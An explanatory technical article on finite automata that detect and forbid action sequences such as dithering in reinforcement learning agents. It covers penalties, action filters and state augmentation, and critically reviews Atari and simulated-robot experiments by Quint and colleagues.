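# Finite automata that forbid action sequences in reinforcement learning agents

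## Why some bad behaviour shows only in a sequence, and what a finite automaton is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Researchers use it to train programs that play video games, steer simulated robots and control industrial plants. The score rarely covers everything the designers care about, so a program can score well and still behave in ways they would rule out. A robot arm may jerk back and forth, or a game-playing program may move left and right repeatedly without getting anywhere. One remedy is to run a deterministic finite automaton alongside the learning program to detect forbidden sequences of actions. This device from the theory of computation reads symbols one at a time and enters a special state when a given pattern is complete. The designers can then lower the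 score each time a forbidden sequence occurs, or block the action that would complete it.

### Agents, states and policies

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, such as a robot's position and speed. The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that rates the step. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, which gives every action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

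A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines these parts. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition: a set of states, a set of actions, a function for the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Under that assumption a policy needs no memory, and *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) notes that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state.

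An agent moving along a corridor of numbered cells might have the rule "never go left, right, left, right". No single move breaks this rule on its own. Banning all left moves would stop the agent from crossing the corridor, and banning the right move from cell 4 would rule out a move that is usually fine. If the agent starts in cell 5 and goes left, right, left, it ends in cell 4, and moving right would complete the forbidden sequence. If it starts in cell 6 and goes left twice, it also ends in cell 4, but moving right is harmless. A policy that receives only the cell number must give that move the same probability in both cases.

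Penalising the sequence doesn't solve this problem. If the agent loses a point whenever it completes the four moves, then it sometimes loses a point for going right from cell 4 and sometimes doesn't, and nothing in the state explains the difference. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) states that, in general, a reward that depends on a whole trajectory violates the Markov assumption, and algorithms built on MDPs are ill-suited to it.

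A policy could take the agent's entire history as input. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines policies this way, as mappings from finite histories to action probabilities. In principle this solves the problem, but in practice there are too many histories to learn from. With only two possible actions, an agent can produce 1,024 different action histories in ten steps and more than a million in twenty. The rule depends only on how much of the forbidden sequence the latest actions have completed, so a finite automaton stores only that.

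### The automaton

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, attach automata to agents in Atari games and simulated robots. Their automaton is the textbook one, with five parts:

- a finite set of states, Q;
- a finite alphabet of symbols, or *tokens*, Σ;
- a transition rule, δ, which gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and token;
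- a start state, q₀;
- a set F of accepting states, which here are the *violating states*: the automaton enters one when a forbidden sequence is complete.

The automaton has its own states, called *automaton states* here to distinguish them from the environment's. The current automaton state is all the automaton stores about the past. An automaton that runs beside an agent to detect forbidden sequences is a *monitor*.

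An environment state can be a screen of pixels or a long list of joint angles, and an automaton that read such states directly would be unmanageable. Quint and colleagues therefore use a *translation function* to turn the state and action at each step into one token, which the automaton reads instead. The designer writes this function, and it limits what any rule can express, because the automaton can't distinguish between state-action pairs that produce the same token.

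The rest of this section uses a toy example in which a panel has one button and one lamp. At every step the lamp comes on with probability one half, regardless of what happened before, and the agent then either presses the button (token p) or waits (token w). A press while the lamp is lit earns one point. The rule is that the agent must never press the button twice in a row. The automaton has three states: *ready*, the start state; *pressed*, which means that the last action was a press; and a violating state, which means that the agent has broken the rule.

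| Automaton state | next state after p | next state after w |
|---|---|---|
| ready | pressed | ready |
| pressed | violating | ready |
| violating | violating | ready |

On the input w, p, w, p, p, the automaton begins in ready and stays there after the first wait. The first press moves it to pressed, the next wait returns it to ready, and the second press moves it to pressed again. The fifth token is a second press in a row, so the automaton enters the violating state. It never has to look back over the input. With two buttons and a rule against pressing either one twice in a row, the designer would have to split the pressed state in two, one for each button, because the automaton would have to store which button was pressed last.

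Drawing tables by hand is tedious, so designers usually start from a *regular expression*, a compact notation for a set of strings. In *Automata-based properties*, a lecture for an Oxford course, Parker (2011) builds regular expressions from single symbols by union (one or the other), concatenation (one after the other) and repetition (any finite number of times, including none). In most programming languages, a vertical bar stands for union and a star for repetition. The button rule forbids every string of the form `(p|w)*pp`, which means any run of presses and waits followed by two presses.

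A *regular language* is a set of strings that some regular expression describes. By Kleene's theorem, which Katoen (2019) recalls in *Verifying Regular Properties*, these are exactly the sets that finite automata can recognise, so software can convert the expression into an automaton. The conversion usually produces a nondeterministic automaton first, which may have several next states for the same symbol. Making it deterministic can increase the number of states exponentially, though in Parker's example, which recognises strings whose second-to-last symbol is β, the number only rises from three to four. The number of states is seldom a problem when the forbidden sequences are a few moves long.

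### Rules that a finite sequence can break

A monitor for forbidden sequences suits only some rules about behaviour over time. A *safety property* is a rule whose every breach shows within finitely many steps. The finite sequence that shows the breach is called a *bad prefix*, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the breach. "Never press twice running" is a safety property, and p, w, p, p is one of its bad prefixes. "Press the button eventually" is a liveness constraint, because the agent may still press after a thousand waits, so no finite sequence proves a breach. Manganaris and colleagues point out that every constraint in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, splits into a safety part and a liveness part. The monitor handles the safety part.

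A safety property is *regular* when its bad prefixes form a regular language. The simplest regular safety properties are invariants, conditions that every state must meet, such as "the temperature stays below the limit". A bad prefix of an invariant is a run of good states, followed by one bad state and then any further states. Katoen's example of a regular safety property that is not an invariant is the rule that a yellow light must come immediately before every red one. As with the corridor rule and the button rule, a red light cannot be judged on its own. Some safety properties require counting without an upper limit, so no finite automaton can monitor them.

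The automata in this literature differ slightly in a way that affects what they can measure. Once the agent has pressed twice in a row, every continuation of that sequence is also a bad prefix, so an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes can never leave its violating state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use automata of this kind, as do Goodall and Belardinelli, and they are suited to checking whether an agent ever breaks a rule. The automaton in the table returns to ready after a wait, so it can also register the next breach. Quint and colleagues use this second kind, writing each forbidden sequence as an expression that ends where the forbidden moves end, and report violations per hundred steps or per episode.

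### The product state

The policy had trouble because the environment state left out the automaton state. The remedy is to use a *product state*, a pair consisting of the environment state and the automaton state. When the agent acts, the environment moves to its next state with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton moves according to its transition rule. The result is still an MDP, but a larger one. The panel has two environment states (lamp lit, lamp dark) and three automaton states, which makes six product states.

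In the product, the button rule again depends only on the present. It forbids every product state whose second component is the violating state. Equivalently, it forbids the press action whenever the automaton is in the "pressed" state.

On the panel, a policy that receives only the lamp and presses with any fixed probability above zero will eventually press twice in a row. The only such policy that is sure to keep the rule never presses, so it earns nothing. A policy that receives the product state can press whenever the lamp is lit and the automaton is ready, and wait otherwise. Starting from ready, the agent takes two steps on average to get a lit lamp and press, then waits one more step, so it averages one point every three steps and never breaks the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli state more generally that, for regular safety properties beyond simple invariants, a policy without memory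 may fail to reach the required level of safety, or may give up reward to reach it.

The same construction lets us check such rules by calculation. Katoen presents the underlying theorem, that a system obeys a regular safety property exactly when its product with the automaton never enters an accepting state. We can therefore check all possible sequences by finding which states the product can reach, and the work grows with the size of the system multiplied by the size of the automaton. Parker applies the probabilistic version to a process that keeps trying until it succeeds, where each attempt fails with probability 1/99 and the rule allows at most two failures. The automaton counts failures up to three. The process breaks the rule only if it fails three times before its first success, so it keeps the rule with probability 1 − (1/99)³, or about 0.999999.

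Such a calculation requires the environment's transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learning agent normally lacks. The agent can still use the product state if the designer feeds the automaton state to the policy as an extra input, a method called *state augmentation*. Quint and colleagues add that if the translation function keeps some memory from step to step, the policy must also receive that information, or the Markov property fails again.

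### Two ways to act on a violation

A monitor that detects violations does not by itself prevent them. The usual framework for building safety into the training objective is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a cost function and a limit d, or several of each, to the MDP. The agent should maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below d. With a monitor, the cost can simply be 1 whenever the automaton enters a violating state and 0 otherwise.

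*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that a constraint on expected cost does not prohibit individual violations, and only keeps the expected cost below the limit over many episodes. The panel gives an example, using long-run averages because they keep the arithmetic simpler than discounted sums. An agent that presses at every lit lamp earns 50 points per hundred steps and breaks the rule 25 times. An agent that always keeps the rule earns about 33. If the designer allows an average of five violations per hundred steps, the best policy uses the whole allowance. When the lamp is lit and the agent has just pressed, it presses again with probability 3/11, and it earns about 37 points per hundred steps. This policy correctly solves the constrained problem, but that is the wrong problem to solve if the rule must never fail. For this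 reason, Goodall and Belardinelli call the framework often inappropriate in highly safety-critical domains.

The simplest way to put the cost c into training is a *penalty*. Each time the automaton reaches a violating state, the designer subtracts λ from the reward, which becomes r − λc. This is a soft constraint because the agent can still break the rule and accept the penalty. In the panel example, the policy with the highest long-run reward breaks the rule at every opportunity if λ is below two thirds of a point, and never breaks it if λ is above that. The threshold is less than the full point a press earns because waiting also has some value, since it returns the automaton to ready, where the next press carries no penalty. No value of λ makes the policy with five violations per hundred steps uniquely optimal.

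For a real game or robot, nobody can work out the tipping point in advance. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that a weighted sum of reward and cost needs tuning and does not guarantee that the agent meets the constraint. Lagrangian methods automate the tuning by raising λ while the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. Quint and colleagues observe that too heavy a penalty can also make the agent needlessly cautious early in training, which slows exploration.

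An *action filter* leaves the reward unchanged and blocks forbidden actions before they happen. In the version that Quint and colleagues built, the agent first chooses freely. The filter then works out which token the choice would produce and which state the automaton would enter. If that is a violating state, the filter switches to the agent's next-best action and checks again, until it finds one that passes. This is a hard constraint, so there is no penalty to tune. On the panel, a filter would turn the crude policy "press at every lit lamp" into the best policy that obeys the rule. It would still be useful to give the agent the automaton state as an input. Without it, the agent again couldn't tell from the state whether a press at a lit lamp would earn a point or be replaced with a wait.

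The filter's guarantee holds only if some permitted action is always available. The panel meets this condition because waiting never breaks the button rule. A rule about collisions may not meet it, since a car one step from a wall may have no safe action left, and a check that looks one step ahead comes too late. That case calls for a *shield*, a component that overrides an action earlier, while the agent can still avoid the violation. Manganaris and colleagues report that shields typically need known dynamics or a simplified discrete model of the environment. They also find the simpler methods, penalties and ending a run at the first violation, brittle in complex environments.

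A penalty shapes the policy only during training, so nothing stops the trained agent from breaking the rule once it is deployed. The designer can run a filter during training, afterwards, or both.

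## Atari games: an automaton that forbids moving back and forth

Automata were used to rule out sequences of actions before the method described here, which began with a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues. Quint and colleagues, with Xu as second author, first posted their framework in 2019 and revised it in 2020. Other researchers had already combined automata with reinforcement learning, often to describe the task an agent should carry out, and work on shields had blocked unsafe actions. Quint's group used automata to describe what the agent should avoid and, unlike the work on shields, also gave the agent the automaton state as an input. *Making Deep Neural Networks Trustworthy* (Quint, 2025) presents the framework again as part of a wider effort to combine neural networks with symbolic structure. In later work, Manganaris and colleagues address robots that must reach several goals in order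 while obeying safety constraints that change along the way.

The simplest tests of the framework use three Atari games. In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In Space Invaders the player slides a ship along the bottom, shooting at enemies above and dodging their bullets. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine that can move in all directions. The two rules that recur across the games forbid *dithering*, moving back and forth within a small area, and *overactuation*, pushing in the same direction for too long. Breaking these rules in a game harms nobody, so the tests show whether the method changes behaviour as intended but provide little evidence about safety in the ordinary sense.

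### Building the automaton

For games where the player moves only sideways, Quint and colleagues define dithering as the moves left, right, left, right or right, left, right, left in direct succession. An automaton that detects both patterns must store how many of the latest moves alternated and which direction came last. Before a violation, the alternating run can be one, two or three moves long and can end in either direction, which gives six states. A start state and a violating state bring the total to eight. In the table below, "left 3" means that the last three moves were left, right, left. The last column covers every other token, such as a wait.

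| Automaton state | after left | after right | after anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | left 1 | right 1 | start |
| left 1 | left 1 | right 2 | start |
| left 2 | left 1 | right 3 | start |
| left 3 | left 1 | violating | start |
| right 1 | left 2 | right 1 | start |
| right 2 | left 3 | right 1 | start |
| right 3 | violating | right 1 | start |
| violating | left 1 | right 1 | start |

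In the sequence left, left, right, left, right, the last four moves form a forbidden sequence. The first left takes the automaton from start to left 1. The second left breaks the alternation but may start a new one, so the automaton stays in left 1 instead of returning to start. The next right takes it to right 2, the next left to left 3, and the final right to the violating state.

The step at the second left is easy to get wrong. Quint and colleagues note in the caption to their diagram of the dithering automaton that every transition not drawn returns to the start state. That convention keeps a diagram readable and gives the right result for a wait, which ends the run. But any diagram that follows it has to include an arrow for left after left. Otherwise the second left sends the automaton back to the start state, and it is one move behind from then on.

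| Move | with an arrow for left after left | without it |
|---|---|---|
| left | left 1 | left 1 |
| left | left 1 | start |
| right | right 2 | right 1 |
| left | left 3 | left 2 |
| right | violating | right 3 |

The faulty automaton ends one move short of a violation. If the agent then goes left again, the automaton registers the violation one step late; otherwise it never does. An action filter built on this automaton would have allowed the fifth move. In general, when a move breaks the current pattern, the automaton has to fall back to the longest stretch of recent moves that could still begin a forbidden sequence, and that stretch is often not empty.

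The violation count also depends on what the designer has the automaton do after a violation. The first table treats the next move as the start of a new run, so an agent that alternates for a hundred steps commits 25 violations. If the violating state had no outgoing arrows and the caption's convention applied, the next move would only reset the automaton, and the count would be 20. The regular expression for the rule is `.*(lrlr|rlrl)`, where the dot stands for any token. It matches again at every further alternating move, which gives 97 violations. An automaton that follows the expression exactly needs nine states, because it must still store the last direction after a violation. Violation counts can be compared between agents only if the same automaton produced them.

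The rule covers only moves that directly follow one another. An agent that goes left and right, waits, and then goes left and right again moves just as pointlessly, but the wait resets the automaton. To catch this too, a designer can change the last column of the table so that a wait leaves the automaton in its current state. A count of violations of the original rule doesn't distinguish an agent that has stopped moving back and forth from one that has only learned to pause.

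### From a move in the game to a cost

Quint and colleagues write the cost of a move as c = G ∘ D ∘ T, where T is the translation function, D is the automaton, and G assigns a number to each automaton state, typically 1 for the violating state and 0 for all others. Strictly, the cost depends on the product state and the action. The automaton returns to its start state at the beginning of each episode.

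For dithering in Breakout or Space Invaders, the translation function is almost trivial, since a move to the left becomes the token for left. The overactuation rule forbids four moves in the same direction in a row. Its automaton can use the same kind of translation and the same number of states, with different transitions. Consecutive lefts lead from left 1 to left 2 to left 3, and a fourth leads to the violating state. A right from any of these left states leads to right 1. This rule restricts a competent player more than the dithering rule does, because purposefully sweeping the paddle across the screen to reach the ball violates it.

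In Seaquest, the overactuation rule also covers up and down, and diagonal moves count towards both of their directions. For example, the sequence left, up-left, down-left, left counts as four lefts in a row. The automaton has to track horizontal and vertical runs at the same time, because four up-left moves would complete both.

The dithering rule for Seaquest is too long to write by hand, so Quint and colleagues used a short Python script to generate every sequence of up to four moves and keep those that return the submarine to its starting point. With eight directions, there are 248 such sequences: 8 with two moves, 24 with three and 216 with four. Some trace small squares (up, right, down, left) or triangles (up, right, down-left), and the shortest are plain reversals, such as right followed by left. Because a single reversal is a violation, the Seaquest rule is much stricter than the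 sideways one, which takes three reversals to violate. The unconstrained agent's higher rate of dithering in Seaquest is partly due to this stricter definition.

The rule's description and its printed expression differ on shooting. According to the description, the script kept only sequences without side effects such as pressing the fire button. But the printed expression pairs each move with a second code, which in the standard numbering of Atari actions is the same move with the fire button pressed. As printed, the rule forbids going right and then left even when the submarine shoots on the way, although two shots from slightly different positions can be good play.

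Two further rules put knowledge of the game into the translation function. The "paddle ball" rule for Breakout limits how far the paddle may stray from the ball. At each step, an image-processing routine finds the ball and the centre of the paddle in the latest frame. If the paddle is more than 10 pixels too far left and the agent does not move right, the function emits an L token. If the paddle is more than 10 pixels too far right and the agent does not move left, it emits an R token. In all other cases, including whenever the ball is outside the area below the bricks, it emits a zero. The automaton only counts consecutive tokens. Three L tokens or three R tokens in a row are a violation, and a zero or a token for the other side resets the count.

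The "danger zone" rule for Space Invaders applies to the nearest bullet falling towards the ship. Its token records whether the bullet is to the left, to the right or above, and whether it is within 12 pixels, between 12 and 24 pixels away, or further off. The ship breaks the rule if it fails to dodge a bullet within 12 pixels, for example by not moving right when the bullet is on its left. The token must therefore also include the ship's move, though the description lists only the bullet's direction and distance. Unlike the other rules, this one needs no memory. A single step can break it, so a simple check of the current state and action could replace the automaton.

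### Penalties and filters in a deep Q-network

The agent in all three games is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in recent frames and estimates, for each available action, the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Quint and colleagues used a standard implementation and changed the network only by adding the automaton state as an extra input after its image-processing layers.

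The penalty λ for each violation changes what the network learns to estimate. The experiments used fixed λ values of 0, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. Suppose an agent in Breakout is in automaton state left 3 and expects slightly more points from moving right than from waiting. The penalty lowers the estimate for moving right by λ, and the agent waits if waiting now has the higher estimate. The estimates for the earlier moves also fall, because they lead to a position where the agent now has one fewer good option.

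A cost that appears only at the violating state gives the network little to learn from, since the first three moves of a dithering sequence look free until the fourth one has happened often enough. Quint and colleagues therefore also tried a *dense cost*, which charges the agent for getting close to a violation and refunds the charge when it backs away. They use

G′(q₋, q) = G(q) + β(γΦ(q) − Φ(q₋)),

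where q₋ and q are the previous and the present automaton states, β sets the size of the extra term and γ is the discount factor. The function Φ measures how near each state is to a violation:

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps from q to the next violation / baseline).

The expected number of steps comes from the agent's recent games, and the baseline is the length of an episode divided by the number of violations the designer allows. With 1,000 steps and 25 allowed violations, the baseline is 40. An automaton state that usually comes 40 steps before a violation has Φ = 0.5, one that comes 4 steps before has about 0.93, and one that comes 200 steps before has about 0.03. When the automaton moves from the 200-step state to the 4-step state, the agent loses about 0.9β in reward, and it regains roughly that much if the automaton returns. These changes in reward largely cancel over a round trip, which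 is why they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

The action filter uses the same estimates. Suppose the automaton is again in left 3, and the network's estimates are 5.1 for right, 5.0 for wait and 4.2 for left. The filter first checks right, which has the highest estimate, by finding the token it would produce and looking up the next automaton state. That is the violating state, so the filter discards right and checks wait. Waiting leads to start, which is not a violation, so the agent waits. The filter needs only one table lookup for each action it checks.

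This procedure relies on three features of the Atari set-up. First, the filter must know the token before the agent acts, so the translation function can use the current screen and the proposed action but not the outcome. Second, the agent must rank its actions, as a DQN does. Quint and colleagues tested the filter only with DQN and note that an agent without such a ranking would need another way to choose a substitute. Third, at least one action must always be permitted. This holds in these games because changing direction or waiting ends an overactuation run, and a step towards the ball satisfies the paddle ball rule. Later work on supervisors deals with rules that can leave the agent with no permitted action.

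### How much the penalties reduced violations

Quint and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps, then counted its violations and points as it played for another 100,000. They repeated this with at least 15 pairs of random seeds for every combination of settings. For comparison, they trained an unconstrained agent with no penalty, filter or automaton state. It scored 272 ± 43 points per episode in Breakout, 2,250 ± 648 in Seaquest and 605 ± 45 in Space Invaders. The table gives the results for the penalty settings with the fewest violations. The ± figures are the standard deviations the paper reports.

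| Game and rule | λ | Violations per 100 steps, unconstrained | Violations per 100 steps, with penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, dithering | 0.001 | 0.12 ± 0.001 | 0.0008 ± 0.0000084 | 264 ± 11 |
| Breakout, overactuation | 0.001 | 13.59 ± 0.025 | 0.45 ± 0.00067 | 297 ± 8 |
| Breakout, paddle ball | 0.0025 | 13.40 ± 0.022 | 6.15 ± 0.0031 | 315 ± 15 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 0.01 | 1.61 ± 0.007 | 0.081 ± 0.001 | 1,609 ± 41 |
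| Seaquest, overactuation | 0.01 | 9.74 ± 0.017 | 2.71 ± 0.0066 | 1,859 ± 479 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.01 | 0.53 ± 0.0064 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 595 ± 20 |
| Space Invaders, overactuation | 0.01 | 10.88 ± 0.011 | 5.39 ± 0.017 | 599 ± 40 |
| Space Invaders, danger zone | 0.005 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 629 ± 29 |

Violations fell in all seven cases where the unconstrained agent committed any. Dithering fell most, by a factor of 150 in Breakout and 20 in Seaquest, and to zero in Space Invaders. Overactuation fell by a factor of 30 in Breakout but only by half in Space Invaders. The danger zone row can't show whether that constraint reduces violations, because the unconstrained agent committed none.

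In Breakout, a very small penalty removed almost all the overactuation violations without lowering the score. At 13.59 violations per hundred steps, the unconstrained agent would have lost about 0.014 points under this penalty, a thousandth of the roughly 14 points it scored. The score held up probably because most of those long sweeps gained no points. While the ball is far away, it hardly matters where the paddle goes, so a tiny penalty is enough to decide between moves of nearly equal value.

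In Seaquest, dithering fell from 1.61 to 0.081 violations per hundred steps, but the score fell by more than a quarter, from 2,250 to 1,609. Quint and colleagues describe the general effect on reward as small, and infer that the penalised agents' episodes were shorter because reward per step did not fall. That holds for Breakout and Space Invaders, but in Seaquest reward per step fell from 0.96 to 0.75, so the penalised agent mostly played worse, and its episodes were only slightly shorter. The unconstrained agents' scores vary so widely that the size of the loss is uncertain. But even the highest-scoring penalty setting for this rule reached only 1,998 ± 540, and it hardly reduced dithering, with 1.58 violations per hundred steps.

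The exact figures warrant caution. The authors chose the best of five penalty sizes, with and without the dense cost, using the same evaluation games they reported, and the lowest of several noisy results tends to look better than a fresh run would. The effect of the penalty size λ is also erratic. For Breakout dithering, a penalty of 0.001 gave 0.0008 violations per hundred steps, while a penalty of 0.005 with the dense cost gave 0.11, practically the same as no penalty. The largest penalty was best at reducing violations for only four of the eight rules, and for none of the three in Breakout, although the paper describes it as generally best. The dense cost gave no consistent advantage, appearing in three of the eight winning combinations.

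The published spreads on the violation rates don't measure how much results vary between training runs, which a designer would want to know before training an agent. One rate is 0.0008 violations per hundred steps, with a spread of 0.0000084. That rate means an average of 0.8 violations in a run of 100,000 steps. Because every run has a whole number of violations, the standard deviation between runs with that average must be at least about fifty times the published spread.

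Quint and colleagues also argue that penalties can raise the score, and they report a second set of results using the highest-scoring settings. Breakout rose to 315 with the paddle ball rule and Space Invaders to 687 ± 17 with the danger zone rule. An increase is plausible for paddle ball because the rule is close to advice on how to play. The Space Invaders increase is harder to attribute to the danger zone rule. Unconstrained agents never broke that rule during evaluation, so the penalty can have mattered only earlier in training, if at all, and picking the best of several settings would produce some increase by chance. In the same results, the best-scoring penalised agent for Space Invaders overactuation scored 647 ± 51 points with a printed rate of 29 violations per hundred steps, nearly three times the unconstrained rate. If that number is not a misprint, an agent trained with a mild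 penalty can break the rule more often than one trained without a penalty.

### What happened with the filter, and after its removal

The agent never broke a rule when the filter ran during evaluation. The design guaranteed this because a permitted action was always available, so the result mainly confirms that the program worked. It was still unclear how much the filter would lower the score and what would happen without it. Quint and colleagues ran it in training and evaluation, in training only, and in evaluation only, and reported the highest-scoring settings for each.

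| Game and rule | Violations per 100 steps, filter in training only | Score, filter in both | Score, filter in training only | Score, filter in evaluation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, dithering | 0.0073 | 295 ± 29 | 277 ± 16 | 275 ± 13 |
| Breakout, overactuation | 0.092 | 302 ± 21 | 320 ± 6 | 315 ± 14 |
| Breakout, paddle ball | 0.11 | 218 ± 23 | 282 ± 11 | 229 ± 12 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 0.01 | 2,285 ± 15 | 2,256 ± 31 | 2,268 ± 24 |
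| Seaquest, overactuation | 8.30 | 1,927 ± 430 | 1,900 ± 502 | 1,896 ± 367 |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.008 | 627 ± 31 | 624 ± 25 | 627 ± 31 |
| Space Invaders, overactuation | 14.62 | 587 ± 59 | 583 ± 51 | 583 ± 61 |
| Space Invaders, danger zone | 0.0 | 614 ± 24 | 734 ± 17 | 614 ± 28 |

For most rules, the filter lowered the score little or not at all compared with the unconstrained agent. Under the Seaquest dithering rule, the filtered agent scored 2,285 with no violations, while the penalised agent with the fewest violations scored 1,609 and still dithered occasionally. An agent can therefore do well in Seaquest without dithering, and the penalised agent's lower score came from how the penalty affected learning. The comparison slightly favours the filter, since its result comes from the settings with the highest score, but even the best-scoring penalised agent stayed below 2,000.

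Paddle ball is the exception. The filtered agent scored about a fifth less than the unconstrained one, and the authors concede that their limit of 10 pixels was too tight for a hard constraint. A good Breakout player sometimes lets the ball go and gets into position for its return, but the filter moves the paddle back at every third step. The same rule did no harm when it was enforced by a penalty, because the agent could break it when that was worthwhile, and did so about six times per hundred steps. How well a hard constraint works therefore depends on how well its designer judges which moves are never worth making.

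Training the agent with the filter made little difference to its score. Quint and colleagues see a slight trend in favour of using the filter in training as well as in evaluation. Scores were higher that way for five of the eight rules, but most of the differences are well within the spread. This is useful for someone who already has a trained agent, because adding the filter afterwards gave the same guarantee at about the same score.

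Removing the filter after training is riskier. In Space Invaders, agents that trained with the overactuation filter and then played without it committed 14.62 violations per hundred steps (± 0.012), more than the 10.88 committed by agents that never had a filter. In Seaquest, their rate was 8.30, not far below the unconstrained agents' 9.74.

A DQN trained with the filter can keep proposing a forbidden action throughout training because it gets no evidence that the action is bad. The filter replaces the action before the game responds and deducts no points for the attempt. If the agent's memory of past play records the substitute, the network gets no examples of the forbidden action in that situation. It then estimates the action's value from similar situations, where continuing in the same direction was often a good move. If the memory records the action the agent first chose, the network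 learns that the forbidden action leads to whatever the substitute earned, which may be good. Once the filter is removed, the game carries out the forbidden action when the agent proposes it.

But agents can also keep avoiding a forbidden behavior after the filter is removed. In all three games, agents trained with the dithering filter dithered at most 0.01 times per hundred steps without it. In Seaquest, that rate is lower than under any penalty, and it came without the loss of points. This is possibly because dithering earns little, so an agent that has learned to score in other ways has no reason to resume it. Holding one direction to cross the screen does earn points, and agents resume it once the filter is gone. This doesn't explain Breakout, though, where overactuation also stayed rare, at 0.092.

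An earlier version of the paper casts doubt on any such pattern. In it, Quint and colleagues counted violations per episode, and their Seaquest agents moved back and forth more after filtered training (10.4 ± 9.0) than unconstrained agents did (6.1 ± 5.7). In Breakout, filtered training nearly eliminated overactuation in the revised results, but in the earlier ones overactuation rose from 61 to 1,485 violations per episode, with a standard deviation of 4,932. The earlier agents played much worse, scoring under 30 points in Breakout, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that designers shouldn't count on a filter to teach an agent the rule, and should leave the filter running if the rule must hold after deployment.

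Agents trained with the danger zone filter scored 734 without it and 614 with it, yet they committed no violations in either case. With no violations to prevent, the filter should never have intervened, so it shouldn't have lowered the score by 120 points. Either the violation count misses situations in which the filter acts, or the gap comes from differences between the runs and settings that produced the two scores.

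The unconstrained agent received neither the penalty nor the automaton state, so none of the comparisons with it can separate the effects of the two. When violations fall from 13.59 to 0.45, for example, the revised tables don't show how much of the drop is due to the penalty and how much to the extra input. The earlier version did include agents that received the penalty but not the automaton state. With a penalty of 10 points, agents that also received the automaton state in its simplest form always committed the fewest violations, fewer than agents with the penalty alone.

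Results were more mixed for agents that trained with a filter and then played without it. In Space Invaders, giving the network the automaton state cut overactuation from 104 violations per episode to 34, but dithering rose from 2.7 to 7.2. With the automaton state as input, a network can treat the third and fourth left moves in a row differently, but it has no incentive to do so unless the fourth also affects the reward.

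## Simulated robots: giving the policy the automaton's state

In the revised Atari experiments, every penalised agent also received the automaton state, so the effects of the penalty and the state cannot be separated. Quint and colleagues also tested their method on simulated robots, where some comparisons change only the policy's input. The robots come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator that provides a running robot and a reaching arm, and Safety Gym, a benchmark in which robots must complete tasks without touching hazards. The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves the policy in small steps. Unlike a deep Q-network, which picks from a short list of moves, a PPO policy can output continuous quantities such as joint forces.

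### Turning an automaton state into network input

A neural network takes numbers as input, but an automaton state is only a label. The state is therefore usually encoded as a *one-hot vector*, a list with one entry per state, where the current state's entry is 1 and all others are 0. The dithering automaton has eight states, so if left 3 is fourth in the list, its vector is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Numbering the states from 1 to 8 instead would imply an order and distances that don't exist.

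Quint and colleagues then shorten this vector to ⌊log₂|Q|⌋ numbers, where |Q| is the number of automaton states and the brackets mean rounding down. Eight states give three numbers, because 2³ = 8. The shortened vector, called an *embedding*, comes from a table of 24 adjustable numbers, with a column of three for each state. The one-hot vector picks out a column. For example, Left 3 might become (0.8, −0.3, 0.1).

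At each step, the automaton reads the token for the previous action and moves to its next state. The program joins the three numbers in that state's column to the rest of the network's input, and the network computes the next action. For the robots, the rest of the input is the observation, a list of sensor readings or joint positions. For Atari games, it is the output of the last image-processing layer, because the earlier layers look for patterns among neighbouring pixels and three extra numbers have no natural place in an image.

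The table starts with random numbers, which training adjusts along with the network's weights. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each number in a network contributed to an error, includes the numbers in the table. If an action taken in left 3 leads to a penalty, the update changes the network's weights and the three numbers in the left 3 column, but not the other seven columns. Until the numbers in the table stop changing much, the extra input is close to noise. In Safety Gym, agents with the automaton state generally did worse than the others in the earliest steps of training, then quickly overtook them.

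The logarithm is a rule of thumb. Eight states need three binary digits, but an embedding's entries can take any value, so in principle a single number could distinguish all eight. Very short embeddings can still make learning harder. For example, the button automaton has three states, so the formula gives it a one-dimensional embedding, which puts the states on a line. If "pressed" lands between the other two, no single threshold separates it from them, and later layers have to learn a more complicated function.

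### New information or easier learning

One reason the automaton state might help is that it gives the policy information missing from its observation. In the Half Cheetah environment, a two-legged robot with six joints learns to run. Its observation gives the positions and speeds of its body parts, but not the forces the policy applied over the last few steps, which the dithering rule depends on. Without the automaton state, a policy that has no memory can't tell when the next reversal will complete a forbidden sequence, however long it trains. The state adds less information for Atari agents, because the recent frames in their input partly reveal their latest moves.

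In Safety Gym, the robot detects hazards through simulated lidar, a set of readings that rise as a hazard gets closer. The translation function sorts the highest reading into one of ten bands, and the robot breaks the rule when it touches a hazard. The policy already receives all the lidar readings, so it could work out the current band itself. The automaton state can only make learning easier, by summarizing for the network how close the nearest hazard is. If that is its only effect, an agent without it should be able to catch up given enough training.

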